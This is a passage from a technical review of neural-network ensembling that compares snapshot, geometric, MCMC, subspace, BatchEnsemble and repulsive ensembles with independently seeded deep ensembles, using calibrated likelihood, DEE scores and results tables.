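Fast Geometric Ensembling, which grew out of Garipov and colleagues' work on low-loss curves, makes much smaller moves in weight space. It starts from a mostly trained network and runs very short learning-rate cycles, saving one copy of the network per cycle.

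In their version for ResNets, Ashukha and colleagues use 160 epochs for the first stage and four for each cycle. The learning rate falls linearly from 0.05 to 0.0005 over the first half of a cycle and rises back over the second half. Training ten members therefore takes 200 epochs, fewer than the 300 they used for one ordinary network.

The method takes little compute because its members move so little. Ashukha and colleagues describe it as more local than snapshots and suggest that it covers a single mode with a set of copies. The members' predictions still differ enough for averaging to help, but the benefit levels off early.

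### Cyclical MCMC

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods draw samples from a probability distribution by taking random steps. For a neural network, the target is the posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the training data. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does this by adding noise to gradient descent:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla U(w_t) + \sqrt{2\eta_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

$U$ is the negative log posterior density, estimated from a batch of examples, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $\epsilon_t$ is standard normal noise. A long enough run with small enough steps would in theory visit each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability, but in practice it tends to stay around one mode. In 2019, Ruqi Zhang and colleagues therefore added a cyclical learning rate, in which large steps move the network to a new region and small noisy steps then sample around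 it.

The schedule has the same cosine shape as for snapshots. Ashukha and colleagues used cycles of 50 epochs, added noise during three epochs of each cycle and saved three copies per cycle, so each member takes about 17 epochs of training. Members from the same cycle are similar, so any new modes have to come from the restarts.

Fort and colleagues tested whether the restarts find functions as different as those from new seeds. Using Zhang and colleagues' code, they trained ResNet-18 networks from three random starting points, each for three 50-epoch cycles. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, predictions from independent runs were more diverse than predictions from different cycles of one run, and the difference was statistically significant.

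The cycles still produced a fair amount of diversity, and Fort and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the shared starting point. That fits the later finding that branching a run partway through reduces disagreement between members. But the test used only three cycles, and a less diverse ensemble isn't necessarily worse for the same training compute.

### Learned lines and simplexes

Instead of saving points along a training run, it is possible to train a whole region of weight space at once. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, did this with a straight line between two sets of weights, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$:

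1. Give both ends independent random weights.
2. For each batch of examples, draw α at random between 0 and 1 and build the network with weights $(1-\alpha)\omega_1 + \alpha\omega_2$.
3. Compute its loss and the gradient g.
4. Update $\omega_1$ with $(1-\alpha)g$ and $\omega_2$ with $\alpha g$, so that the nearer end moves more.

They also added a penalty, $\beta\cos^2(\omega_1,\omega_2)$, which pushes the two weight vectors towards being perpendicular. The method trains both ends and everything between them in a single run, whereas the search for a curve starts from two finished networks.

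Keeping a second copy of each weight adds very little computation to training. An ordinary convolutional layer uses each weight once per image at each position in its output. For a batch of 128 images and a 16 × 16 output, that is 32,768 operations per weight, while updating a second copy of the weight takes only a handful.

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, averaging the predictions of two networks from near opposite ends of the line came close to, matched or beat an ensemble of two independent networks, which needs twice as much training. The penalty was necessary because the networks on the line were otherwise too alike to make a good ensemble. The two ends it produces count as distinct modes, even though they share a basin.

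Lion and colleagues needed teachers from other basins to build a strong ensemble within a single basin. Learned lines don't require teachers, although the evidence covers only pairs of networks. In their clearest demonstration, Wortsman and colleagues found two linearly connected networks on ImageNet that were individually no better than ordinary ones but made a better ensemble than two independent networks. They trained that line for 300 epochs, compared with 100 for each ordinary network, so the result shows that such a pair is possible, but finding it took more training than two independent runs.

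Adding more members is harder. A line generalises to a simplex, which is a triangle for three sets of weights and a tetrahedron for four. Wortsman and colleagues trained a simplex with six corners and averaged six networks drawn at random from it. This average was less accurate than the average of just two networks from opposite ends of a line. Random draws tend to fall towards the middle of the simplex, and the corners were closer together when there were more of them.

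Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, start from a finished network instead and grow a simplex S around it one corner at a time. Each new corner minimises

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathcal{L}(\phi_h) - \lambda\log V(S)$$

where the $\phi_h$ are H random points in the simplex, V(S) is its volume, and λ sets how strongly the method favours a large simplex. The first term keeps the loss low throughout, while the second stops the simplex from shrinking to a point.

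Adding a corner to a simplex takes 10 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, compared with 200 for training a new network. In the full method, Benton and colleagues train several independent networks and grow a simplex from each. With three VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, this cut the error from about 6.2% to about 5.7%, and it beat deep ensembles at every training budget they plotted.

The simplex ensemble averages 25 random draws, so prediction takes 25 forward passes, compared with three for the original three networks. Each training step also uses H = 5 networks, so an epoch of simplex training can take up to five times as much compute as an ordinary one. Adding two corners to each of the three networks takes 60 epochs in total, which could equal as many as 300 ordinary epochs, enough to train another one and a half networks. The variety between modes still comes from independent seeds, because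 each simplex only adds networks around one mode.

### Why raw likelihood can rank methods wrongly

The studies so far use different networks, budgets and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Ashukha and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison in 2020, and they first addressed how to score uncertainty estimates.

A model's NLL depends partly on its overall confidence, which temperature scaling can easily correct. One method can therefore look better than another simply because its default confidence happens to suit the test set.

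Suppose classifier A is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Classifier B is right on 88% and always gives 0.88. Their NLLs are 0.470 and 0.367, so B looks better. Dividing A's logits by a temperature of 2.1 lowers its confidence to 0.90 and its NLL to 0.325. B's confidence already matches its accuracy, so changing its temperature can't lower its NLL, and A now has the better score.

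This happened with real networks too. On CIFAR-10, several methods that sample around one solution seemed to beat a single ordinary network, but calibration removed most of their lead on every architecture except VGG. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles rose to first place for VGG and Wide ResNet once every method used its best temperature.

Ashukha and colleagues therefore compare calibrated log-likelihoods. They split the test set randomly in half, fit the temperature on each half and measure the log-likelihood on the other, then average the results over five random splits.

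### The deep ensemble equivalent score

A difference of 0.02 in calibrated likelihood means little to most readers, and its importance varies between datasets. Ashukha and colleagues translate it into a number of independent networks. For a method m with k members, the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) is

$$\text{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

where CLL is the average calibrated log-likelihood and DE stands for a deep ensemble of l networks. Straight lines between whole numbers of networks give the fractional values. To draw the reference curves, Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on both CIFAR datasets, 1,024 in all, and another 50 on ImageNet.

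A later study shows how to read the score. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling*, tested ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet. One network had an NLL of 1.683 and two independent networks had 1.499. A BatchEnsemble with four members scored 1.607, which lies between them:

$$\text{DEE} = 1 + \frac{1.683-1.607}{1.683-1.499} = 1.41$$

So the four members were worth 1.41 independent networks, although they needed four forward passes.

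The next table gives Ashukha and colleagues' scores. The CIFAR ranges cover VGG-16, two ResNets and a Wide ResNet, except for dropout, which they tested only on VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet. SWA-Gaussian samples weights from a normal distribution around one solution, and variational inference learns a mean and a spread for every weight.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 members | CIFAR-10, 100 members | CIFAR-100, 10 members | CIFAR-100, 100 members | ImageNet, 50 members |
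|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot Ensembles | 2.0–4.7 | 17.2–100 | 1.9–5.4 | 6.2–26.8 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical MCMC | 1.6–2.6 | 4.1–10.5 | 2.0–3.3 | 12.2–28.2 | not tested |
| Fast Geometric Ensembling | 1.7–2.4 | 2.9–5.8 | 2.3–4.4 | 4.7–9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWA-Gaussian | 1.5–2.9 | 2.0–4.6 | 2.2–4.2 | 3.6–6.0 | not tested |
| Variational inference | 1.0–2.0 | 1.3–2.6 | 1.3–1.8 | 1.5–2.4 | 1.2 |
| Dropout | 1.0–1.3 | 1.1–1.4 | 1.0–1.4 | 1.1–1.5 | not tested |

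Ten members never matched more than 5.4 independent networks. With 100 members, the methods that restart with a high learning rate outperformed the rest, which supports the idea that reaching several modes matters. Methods that stay near one solution leveled off at the equivalent of a few independent networks, however many samples they drew.

The highest scores need careful interpretation. On CIFAR-10, about 70 Wide ResNet snapshots matched 100 independent networks, but Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks were undertrained, which would inflate the snapshots' score. The scale also exaggerates small differences, because large deep ensembles improve very slowly as networks are added. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, 100 snapshots scored 32.6, but their calibrated NLL was only slightly lower than that of ten independent networks (0.107 versus 0.112).

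On ImageNet, going from 25 to 50 snapshots raised the score only from 4.0 to 4.2. Ashukha and colleagues attribute this to poor learning-rate settings, which they took unchanged from the original paper. The result is stronger evidence that the method is sensitive to its settings than that snapshots can't work on large datasets.

### Equal training or equal inference

The DEE score does not include epochs or forward passes, but a fair comparison has to. The table adds both for ResNet-110. Its training figures are calculated from the cycle lengths that Ashukha and colleagues used, with 300 epochs as one full run.

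| Method | Forward passes | Training, in full runs | DEE, CIFAR-10 | DEE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots, 10 members | 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Snapshots, 100 members | 100 | 13.3 | 32.6 | 6.2 |
| Cyclical MCMC, 10 members | 10 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Cyclical MCMC, 100 members | 100 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 12.2 |
| Fast Geometric Ensembling, 10 members | 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Fast Geometric Ensembling, 100 members | 100 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

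If training compute is the limit, a method beats independent seeds whenever its DEE is higher than its training compute, measured in single-network training runs. Eleven of the twelve scores meet this condition. The most efficient method is Fast Geometric Ensembling with ten members on CIFAR-100, which matches three independently trained networks with two-thirds of the training compute of one. Across the CIFAR experiments, Ashukha and colleagues found that these methods typically matched deep ensembles while using two to five times fewer training epochs.

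If computation at prediction time is the main constraint, a method's score has to exceed its number of forward passes, and all twelve scores are far below that. An ensemble that takes less computation to train could need up to 25 times as much computation per prediction as a deep ensemble of the same quality. For a model that makes millions of predictions, this extra computation would soon outweigh any saved in training.

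The best method also depends on the training budget. Fast Geometric Ensembling needs the least training to match three independently trained networks on CIFAR-100, but 50 members match only 4.2 networks and 100 members 4.7, so it is unlikely ever to match ten. Snapshots on the same dataset used as much training as 13.3 separate runs to match 6.2 networks, so training networks from different seeds would have been a better use of that budget.

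These comparisons also assume that each independent network needs all 300 epochs. Ashukha and colleagues lengthened training because shorter runs left the networks underfitted. Huang and colleagues' short runs suggest that an ensemble can tolerate some underfitting on CIFAR-100 but little on CIFAR-10. Tuning the length of the independent runs would make the comparison fairer to independent seeds.

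Ashukha and colleagues averaged one ImageNet network's predictions over 50 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. The calibrated NLL was 0.805, the same as for ten independent networks each given the central crop. Any ensemble that needs 50 forward passes should have to beat this single-mode baseline. Augmentation also helps deep ensembles. With 50 networks, each given a different random crop, the NLL fell from 0.788 to 0.739.

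Yun and colleagues later reduced the computation needed for inference. They trained independent networks, found low-loss curves between them, and then trained a small "bridge" network to predict the output of the network at the middle of each curve. The bridge reuses features that the main network has already computed. On Tiny ImageNet, one main network with one small bridge had a DEE of 2.28 and used 5% more computation than a single forward pass. Three small bridges raised the DEE to 3.68 and the extra computation to 15%.

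The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where one small bridge gave a DEE of 1.42. Likelihood also makes the method look slightly better than accuracy does. On Tiny ImageNet, the network with one bridge had a DEE above 2 but was 64.6% accurate, compared with 65.5% for two independent networks. Bridges therefore make it possible to benefit from several modes with little compute at prediction time, but they don't reduce training compute, because the modes still come from separate runs.

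### BatchEnsemble's nearly identical members

BatchEnsemble is designed to save memory as well as prediction time. Its members share their weight matrices and differ only in how they rescale them. Zamyatin and colleagues, whose 2026 measurements of disagreement appeared earlier, also compared BatchEnsemble's accuracy and uncertainty with those of a deep ensemble. Both ensembles had four members, and MC dropout averaged four forward passes. The corrupted images come from the most severe level of CIFAR-10-C.

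| Test | Single network | MC dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.152 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10-C, accuracy | 55.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C, NLL | 2.545 | 2.054 | 2.357 | 1.682 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ECE | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.206 |
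| SVHN, AUROC | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| SVHN, FPR95 | 31.8% | 32.4% | 29.7% | 19.9% |

BatchEnsemble's results are close to the single network's on every line. The NLL and ECE figures are not temperature-scaled, so part of the deep ensemble's lead on those two metrics may come from better default confidence, but that can't explain the deep ensemble's higher accuracy. In Yun and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet test, BatchEnsemble was also close to a single network, with four members reaching 62.4% accuracy compared with 62.7%.

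Zamyatin and colleagues examined the members directly by training small fully connected networks on MNIST. BatchEnsemble's members almost never disagreed, even on corrupted or unfamiliar images, and the cosine similarity of their weights was close to 1. The deep ensemble's members clearly differed in both their predictions and their weights.

BatchEnsemble mainly saved memory. It had 11.2 million parameters, compared with 44.7 million for the deep ensemble. Every member still had to process every example, so training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network.

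Zamyatin and colleagues also tried a version that rescales the weights inside each convolutional filter, which lets the members differ more. On CIFAR-10, disagreement rose from 0.002 to 0.010, still well below the deep ensemble's 0.037. AUROC on SVHN improved from 0.888 to 0.911, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.8% to 93.1%.

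## Does pushing members apart beat independent seeds?

For large image classifiers, pushing ensemble members apart during training has brought small gains at best, and it has often made the ensemble worse. It has worked better with small networks, on some regression problems, and when training pushes members apart only on inputs unlike the training data.

These experiments test deliberate multi-mode training more directly than most because they usually compare against an ordinary deep ensemble and mainly change the training objective.

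### The repulsive update

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all n members at the same time. At each step, member i moves according to

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\left[\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right]$$

where ε is the step size and D is the training data. The first term in the brackets moves the member towards weights with a high posterior probability. In practice, this is gradient descent on the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. An ordinary deep ensemble uses this term alone.

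The second term is the repulsion. It depends on a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two members are:

$$k(w_i,w_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|w_i-w_j\|^2}{h}\right)$$

The kernel is 1 for identical weights and falls towards 0 as the weights move apart. The number h sets how far the repulsion reaches. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_{w_i} k(w_i,w_j) = \frac{2}{h}(w_j-w_i)\,k(w_i,w_j)$$

This gradient points from member i towards member j, since moving closer makes them more similar. The update subtracts the gradient, which pushes member i away from member j.

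Repulsive members have to train together because each member's update depends on all the others. This is a practical drawback, since independently seeded members can train at different times or on different machines.

### Two members, near and far

For two members a distance d apart, the repulsion on each has size

$$F(d) = \frac{2d}{h}\cdot\frac{k}{1+k}, \qquad k = e^{-d^2/h}$$

The 1 in the denominator is a member's similarity to itself. With h = 1, the values are:

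| Distance d | Kernel k | Repulsion F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |

The repulsion is strongest at a distance of about 0.86. It is weak between near-copies and zero between exact copies, so members still need different initial weights to separate. At a distance of 3, members train almost independently.

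Networks from different seeds start far apart, so a fixed h could leave them with no repulsion. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore keep adjusting h to the median distance between members, which worked better than a fixed value. If h always equals d², for example, the force is 0.54/d, which fades much more slowly as d grows than the force with a fixed h.

Repulsion matters most when the posterior has only one mode. Suppose a model has a single weight w, with a normal posterior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term of the update is then −w, so two ordinary members both end at 0 and have no spread. With repulsion and h = 1, they settle at about −0.52 and 0.52, where the pull toward 0 balances the repulsion. Their spread is then about half that of the true posterior.

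### The link to the Bayesian posterior

D'Angelo and Fortuin chose this form of repulsion because it has a Bayesian interpretation. Let π(w) be the posterior density and ρ(w) the density of ensemble members in weight space. Suppose every member moves with velocity

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \nabla\log\pi(w) - \nabla\log\rho(w)$$

The first part moves members towards probable weights, and the second moves them away from crowded regions. This motion reduces the KL divergence between ρ and π, and the members stop moving when the two densities are equal. The ensemble is then a sample from the posterior.

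The density ρ is unknown, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate it by centring a kernel on each member:

$$\hat\rho(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j k(w,w_j)$$

The fraction in the update is exactly the gradient of log ρ̂. An arbitrary push would also spread the members out, but it wouldn't generally lead them to the posterior.

The guarantee applies only as the number of members goes to infinity, when the density estimate becomes exact. The image experiments used 50 or 20 members, in weight spaces with roughly 100,000 dimensions or more. That is too few points to estimate a density well in such a space, and the theory doesn't establish how well a small repulsive ensemble will predict.

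Repulsion also becomes a smaller part of the update as the training set grows, because the log posterior adds up evidence from all N training examples while the repulsion doesn't grow with N. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), which applies the method to particle physics, makes this explicit by averaging the data loss over examples and dividing the repulsion by N. The shrinking share is correct for a Bayesian method, since more data leaves fewer plausible weights, but it also limits how far repulsion can move a network trained on a large dataset.

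### Repelling predictions instead of weights

Moving weights apart doesn't guarantee different predictions, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion in function space, where the kernel compares the members' outputs on a batch of training examples:

1. Run every member on the batch.
2. Combine the loss gradient with the repulsion to find how each member's outputs should change.
3. Use the chain rule to convert that into a change in the member's weights.

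If $f_i$ holds member i's outputs on the batch and R is the normalised repulsion calculated from those outputs, the update direction is

$$\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial w_i}\right)^{\!\top}\bigl[\nabla_{f_i}\log p(f_i \mid D) - R\bigr]$$

The first test was a curve-fitting problem with a gap between two clusters of training points. A model should be uncertain in the gap because many different curves fit the data. Ordinary deep ensembles and ensembles with weight-space repulsion were both too confident there. Ensembles with function-space repulsion closely matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as a reference for the true posterior.

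### Results on images

The image experiments are less favourable. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained 50 small fully connected networks on FashionMNIST, with MNIST digits as the OOD data, and 20 ResNet32 networks on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers. They scored OOD detection by the entropy of the averaged prediction and by the disagreement between members. The table shows the versions that use the kernel density estimate described above.

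| Dataset and method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, deep ensemble | 91.12% | 0.129 | 0.012 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| FashionMNIST, weight repulsion | 91.24% | 0.128 | 0.014 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| FashionMNIST, function repulsion | 91.26% | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 85.55% | 0.277 | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
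| CIFAR-10, weight repulsion | 85.90% | 0.276 | 0.053 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| CIFAR-10, function repulsion | 84.89% | 0.282 | 0.044 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

On FashionMNIST, function-space repulsion slightly improved every score except ECE. A simpler method, giving the members different regularisation strengths without repulsion, did as well on the AUROC computed from disagreement (0.981).

On CIFAR-10, weight-space repulsion raised accuracy by about a third of a point and slightly worsened OOD detection. Function-space repulsion lowered accuracy, and it improved detection based on disagreement but made detection based on entropy much worse. Users can choose either score, and the highest detection result across both was 0.843, which the ordinary deep ensemble achieved using entropy.

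D'Angelo and Fortuin's CIFAR-10 figures don't support their summary that all their methods improve on deep ensembles in accuracy and diversity. All three function-space versions were less accurate than the deep ensemble. All three weight-space versions were slightly less diverse by their measure, the ratio of disagreement on OOD images to disagreement on test images.

The CIFAR-10 baseline is also weak. These 20 networks were 85.6% accurate, while Lion and colleagues' ordinary ensemble of five shallower ResNet20 networks was 94.4% accurate. Better training would probably have helped far more than any form of repulsion did.

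### Many minima and few members

In the one-weight example, repulsion matters because both members would otherwise end in the same place. A deep network's loss landscape has many minima, and different seeds mostly reach different ones even without repulsion. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, argue that this is why repulsion makes so little difference.

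They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the probability of a member of an ordinary deep ensemble reaching a given minimum is the probability that its initial weights start at a point from which gradient descent leads there. The resulting distribution depends on how the initial weights are drawn and isn't the Bayesian posterior. They then build an ensemble with both repulsion and random noise, and prove that its members converge to the target distribution, given infinitely many members and unlimited training time.

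The repulsive ensemble had a lower NLL than the ordinary one on only two of eight regression datasets, although the theory seems to favour repulsion. An ensemble with noise but no repulsion was best on three datasets, and the ordinary ensemble was best on another three.

To explain this, Wild and colleagues used a one-dimensional loss, −|sin θ|, over a range with 2,000 equally good minima. They trained 20 members from the same starting points with each of the three methods. The members fell into the same minima with every method, and their final positions barely differed. Repulsion and noise can shift a member slightly within its valley, but they rarely move it to another.

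Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, accept that random initial weights are enough to put members in different minima, but point out that different minima can still give similar predictions. They conclude that repulsion should act on predictions rather than on weights. Fort and colleagues' measurements suggest that networks trained from scratch with different seeds already make quite different predictions, so the remaining question is whether more disagreement would help.

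### The exact trade-off between diversity and member quality

An ensemble's loss is exactly the average loss of its members minus a diversity term. For M members and a true label y, the NLL splits as

$$-\log\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\bigl[-\log p_m(y)\bigr] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\log\frac{\bar p(y)}{p_m(y)}$$

The last sum is never negative. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) calls it the Jensen gap and uses it to measure diversity. It depends on the true label, unlike the mutual information that detectors use.

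Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, extend the split to any loss that can be differentiated twice. With equally weighted members, the diversity is

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^\top H_m\,(f_m-\bar f)$$

where $f_m$ is a member's output, $\bar f$ is the average output, and $H_m$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at a point between the two. For squared error, this is simply the variance of the members' predictions.

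More diversity therefore helps only if the gain in diversity exceeds any increase in the average member loss. In the earlier example with members at 0.9 and 0.3, moving the weaker one to 0.1 raises diversity by 0.367 but raises the average member loss by 0.549, so the ensemble does worse.

Pushing members apart can add almost no diversity when their predictions are confident and correct. Suppose two members give the true class the same probability, and we want to make them differ without changing their average loss. The product of their probabilities must stay the same, and neither can exceed 1, so diversity is largest when one member's probability reaches 1.

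| Starting probability for both | Average member loss | Probabilities at maximum diversity | Largest possible diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 and 0.25 | 0.223 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 and 0.81 | 0.0055 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1 and 0.98 | 0.00005 |

An unsure pair can reduce its ensemble loss by almost a third, from 0.693 to 0.470, by disagreeing. A pair at 0.99 gains almost nothing, so a penalty can increase disagreement only by making the members worse. The table also overstates the benefit of diversity, because it assumes that one member can become certain of the right answer, which training can't ensure on unseen images.

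### Almost 600 ensembles with altered diversity

Abe and colleagues tested this trade-off on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. They changed the training loss to

$$\text{average member loss} - \beta \times \text{diversity}$$

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary independent training. A positive β encourages diversity and a negative β discourages it. (Their notation uses the opposite sign.) They measured diversity in four ways: the Jensen gap, the variance of the probabilities given to the true class, and two versions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

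The ensembles had four members, or three on ImageNet. The small networks were ResNet8 and LeNet, an early convolutional network. The large ones included ResNet18, VGG-11, Wide ResNets and DenseNets. The table shows how each kind of intervention affected test accuracy. A change counts only if the accuracy differs from the ordinary ensemble's by more than two standard errors.

| Intervention | Worse | No clear change | Better |
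|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging diversity, small networks | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Encouraging diversity, large networks | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Discouraging diversity, small networks | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Discouraging diversity, large networks | 26% | 50% | 24% |

None of the four measures consistently improved the large networks. The most successful, one of the Jensen–Shannon versions, helped in 21% of cases and hurt in 50%. NLL, Brier score and ECE followed similar trends, as did accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

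On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet18 networks was 71.5% accurate. Encouraging diversity with β = 0.5 reduced this to 71.1%, and β = 0.9 reduced it to 70.2%.

This happens because a diversity penalty can't separate mistakes from correct predictions. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the penalty increased diversity the most. This was true of both small and large networks, but the penalty can do more harm to large ones because more of their predictions are already confident and correct. For example, an ensemble of ResNet50 networks made about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were right.

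Two further experiments support this account. With squared error, predictions have no ceiling as probabilities do, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. When Abe and colleagues trained large networks with squared error, encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. Label smoothing, which trains classifiers to be less confident, reduced the harm from the penalty but didn't reverse the trend.

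It is less clear why discouraging diversity does so little damage to large networks. Abe and colleagues suggest that it may act like making each network larger, which also reduces the variation between runs, but they do not test this.

The study tests only penalties on predictions, not weight-space repulsion, so it doesn't directly contradict the small accuracy gains D'Angelo and Fortuin found with that method. Their function-space results on CIFAR-10 fit the pattern, since the kernel acted on training images and accuracy fell. Abe and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted data but not detection of OOD inputs, where extra disagreement could be useful even if it worsens predictions on familiar inputs.

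### Training the ensemble as a single model

With β = 1 and the Jensen gap as the diversity measure, the training loss is the loss of the ensemble itself. This is joint training, and it seems the obvious thing to do, since the ensemble's loss is what matters at test time. Jeffares and colleagues compared it with independent training on ImageNet for eight kinds of ensemble, and independent training won every time. These are four of the results:

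| Ensemble | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Three ResNet-34s | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| Five ResNet-18s | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| Three DenseNets | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| Five SqueezeNets | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Jeffares and colleagues call the cause learner collusion. Suppose two regression models are estimating a quantity whose true value is 5. One predicts 5 + s and the other 5 − s. Their average is right for any s, the average member loss is s², and the diversity is also s². The training objective is therefore

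$$s^2 - \beta s^2 = (1-\beta)\,s^2$$

When β is below 1, the objective still pulls the members back towards 5. At β = 1 it no longer does, so predictions of 105 and −95 score as well as two predictions of 5. Above 1, the objective falls without limit as the members move apart, which Jeffares and colleagues prove for a wide class of losses.

Such diversity contains no information about the input. To measure how common it was, they trained ensembles on four regression datasets and subtracted from each member's predictions its constant offset relative to the ensemble's average. At β = 1, this typically removed about half of the diversity without changing the ensemble's predictions. The members had also come to depend on one another, and removing a few at random greatly increased the error.

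Low training loss from collusion doesn't carry over well to new data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, jointly trained ensembles had a much larger gap between training and test loss than independent ones.

In most of these experiments, the damage appeared only as β approached 1, so Jeffares and colleagues consider partial joint training a possible direction for future work. This is consistent with the smaller losses Abe and colleagues found on ImageNet with β = 0.5 and 0.9. A weak penalty may do little harm, but it is worth using only if it improves on β = 0.

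### Diversity from different architectures

Combining networks that have different architectures or training methods can also increase diversity without a penalty. Abe and colleagues drew on 304 separately trained networks to build 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each combining networks of similar quality. They compared these with 25 ensembles whose members all shared one architecture.

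When their members were equally good on average, mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than ensembles of independent seeds. This is modest support for deliberate diversity that doesn't make individual members worse.

Choosing stronger members mattered much more. On both familiar and shifted data, the best ensembles consisted of the most accurate networks, even though those networks made very similar predictions. Choosing weaker networks because they disagreed more would make the ensemble worse.

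Older ensemble methods show the opposite pattern. Abe and colleagues found that among random forests, which average many decision trees, the most diverse was also the best. Widening small ResNets also improved the ensemble and increased its diversity at first. Beyond a certain width, diversity fell, and the ensemble kept improving only because its members did. Seeking diversity is therefore good advice for weak models but not for the large networks now in common use.

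### Disagreement away from the training data

A repulsion penalty does less harm if it applies only to inputs that have no correct label. Steger and colleagues applied function-space repulsion to images outside the training classes. They took some from other datasets and made others by cutting training images into patches and shuffling the patches until the original label no longer made sense.

To reduce computation, they froze one trained network and gave it ten output layers, each acting as a member. They trained on DirtyMNIST, which mixes clear digits with ambiguous ones that could belong to several classes. A good measure of uncertainty about the model should be high for unfamiliar images and low for ambiguous digits, since the training data includes many ambiguous digits. The last column of the table shows how well disagreement between members separates unfamiliar images from ambiguous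 digits.

| Images on which members repel | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, ambiguous vs unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.53% | 1.00% | 0.962 |
| Training images | 83.24% | 1.18% | 0.954 |
| Shuffled patches (best of three versions) | 83.50% | 1.05% | 0.991 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.52% | 1.18% | 0.995 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks, no repulsion | 83.31% | 5.01% | 0.939 |

Repulsion on the training images made every score worse, as expected from Abe and colleagues' argument. Repulsion on shuffled patches or EMNIST improved the separation with almost no loss of accuracy. Repulsion between the weights of the output layers had no effect on any score.

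This is some of the best evidence for pushing members apart, but it doesn't separate the effect of repulsion from that of the extra images, which the deep ensemble didn't have. EMNIST was also especially good preparation because two of the three unfamiliar test sets contained handwritten characters, although the shuffled patches came only from the training set. An ensemble may not be necessary for this task, since a single network scored 0.9996 with a method that measures how close an image's internal features are to those of the training data.

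### Repulsion in physics and astronomy

Repulsive ensembles have found more use in physics, where the goal is often an error bar on a continuous quantity. *Repulsive Ensembles for Bayesian Inference in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) has the clearest positive result. A physics-informed network learns a function that fits data and satisfies a known equation. The paper reports that ordinary ensembles vastly underestimated the uncertainty in these predictions, while repulsive ensembles agreed well with Monte Carlo estimates wherever those were available. Splitting the density estimate into lower-dimensional parts improved the results.

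These networks may benefit because the equation tightly constrains the functions they can learn. If nearly every seed leads to the same function, the problem is closer to the one-weight example than to image classification. The paper also measures success by agreement with the Bayesian posterior, whereas the image studies mostly use accuracy and NLL on labelled test data.

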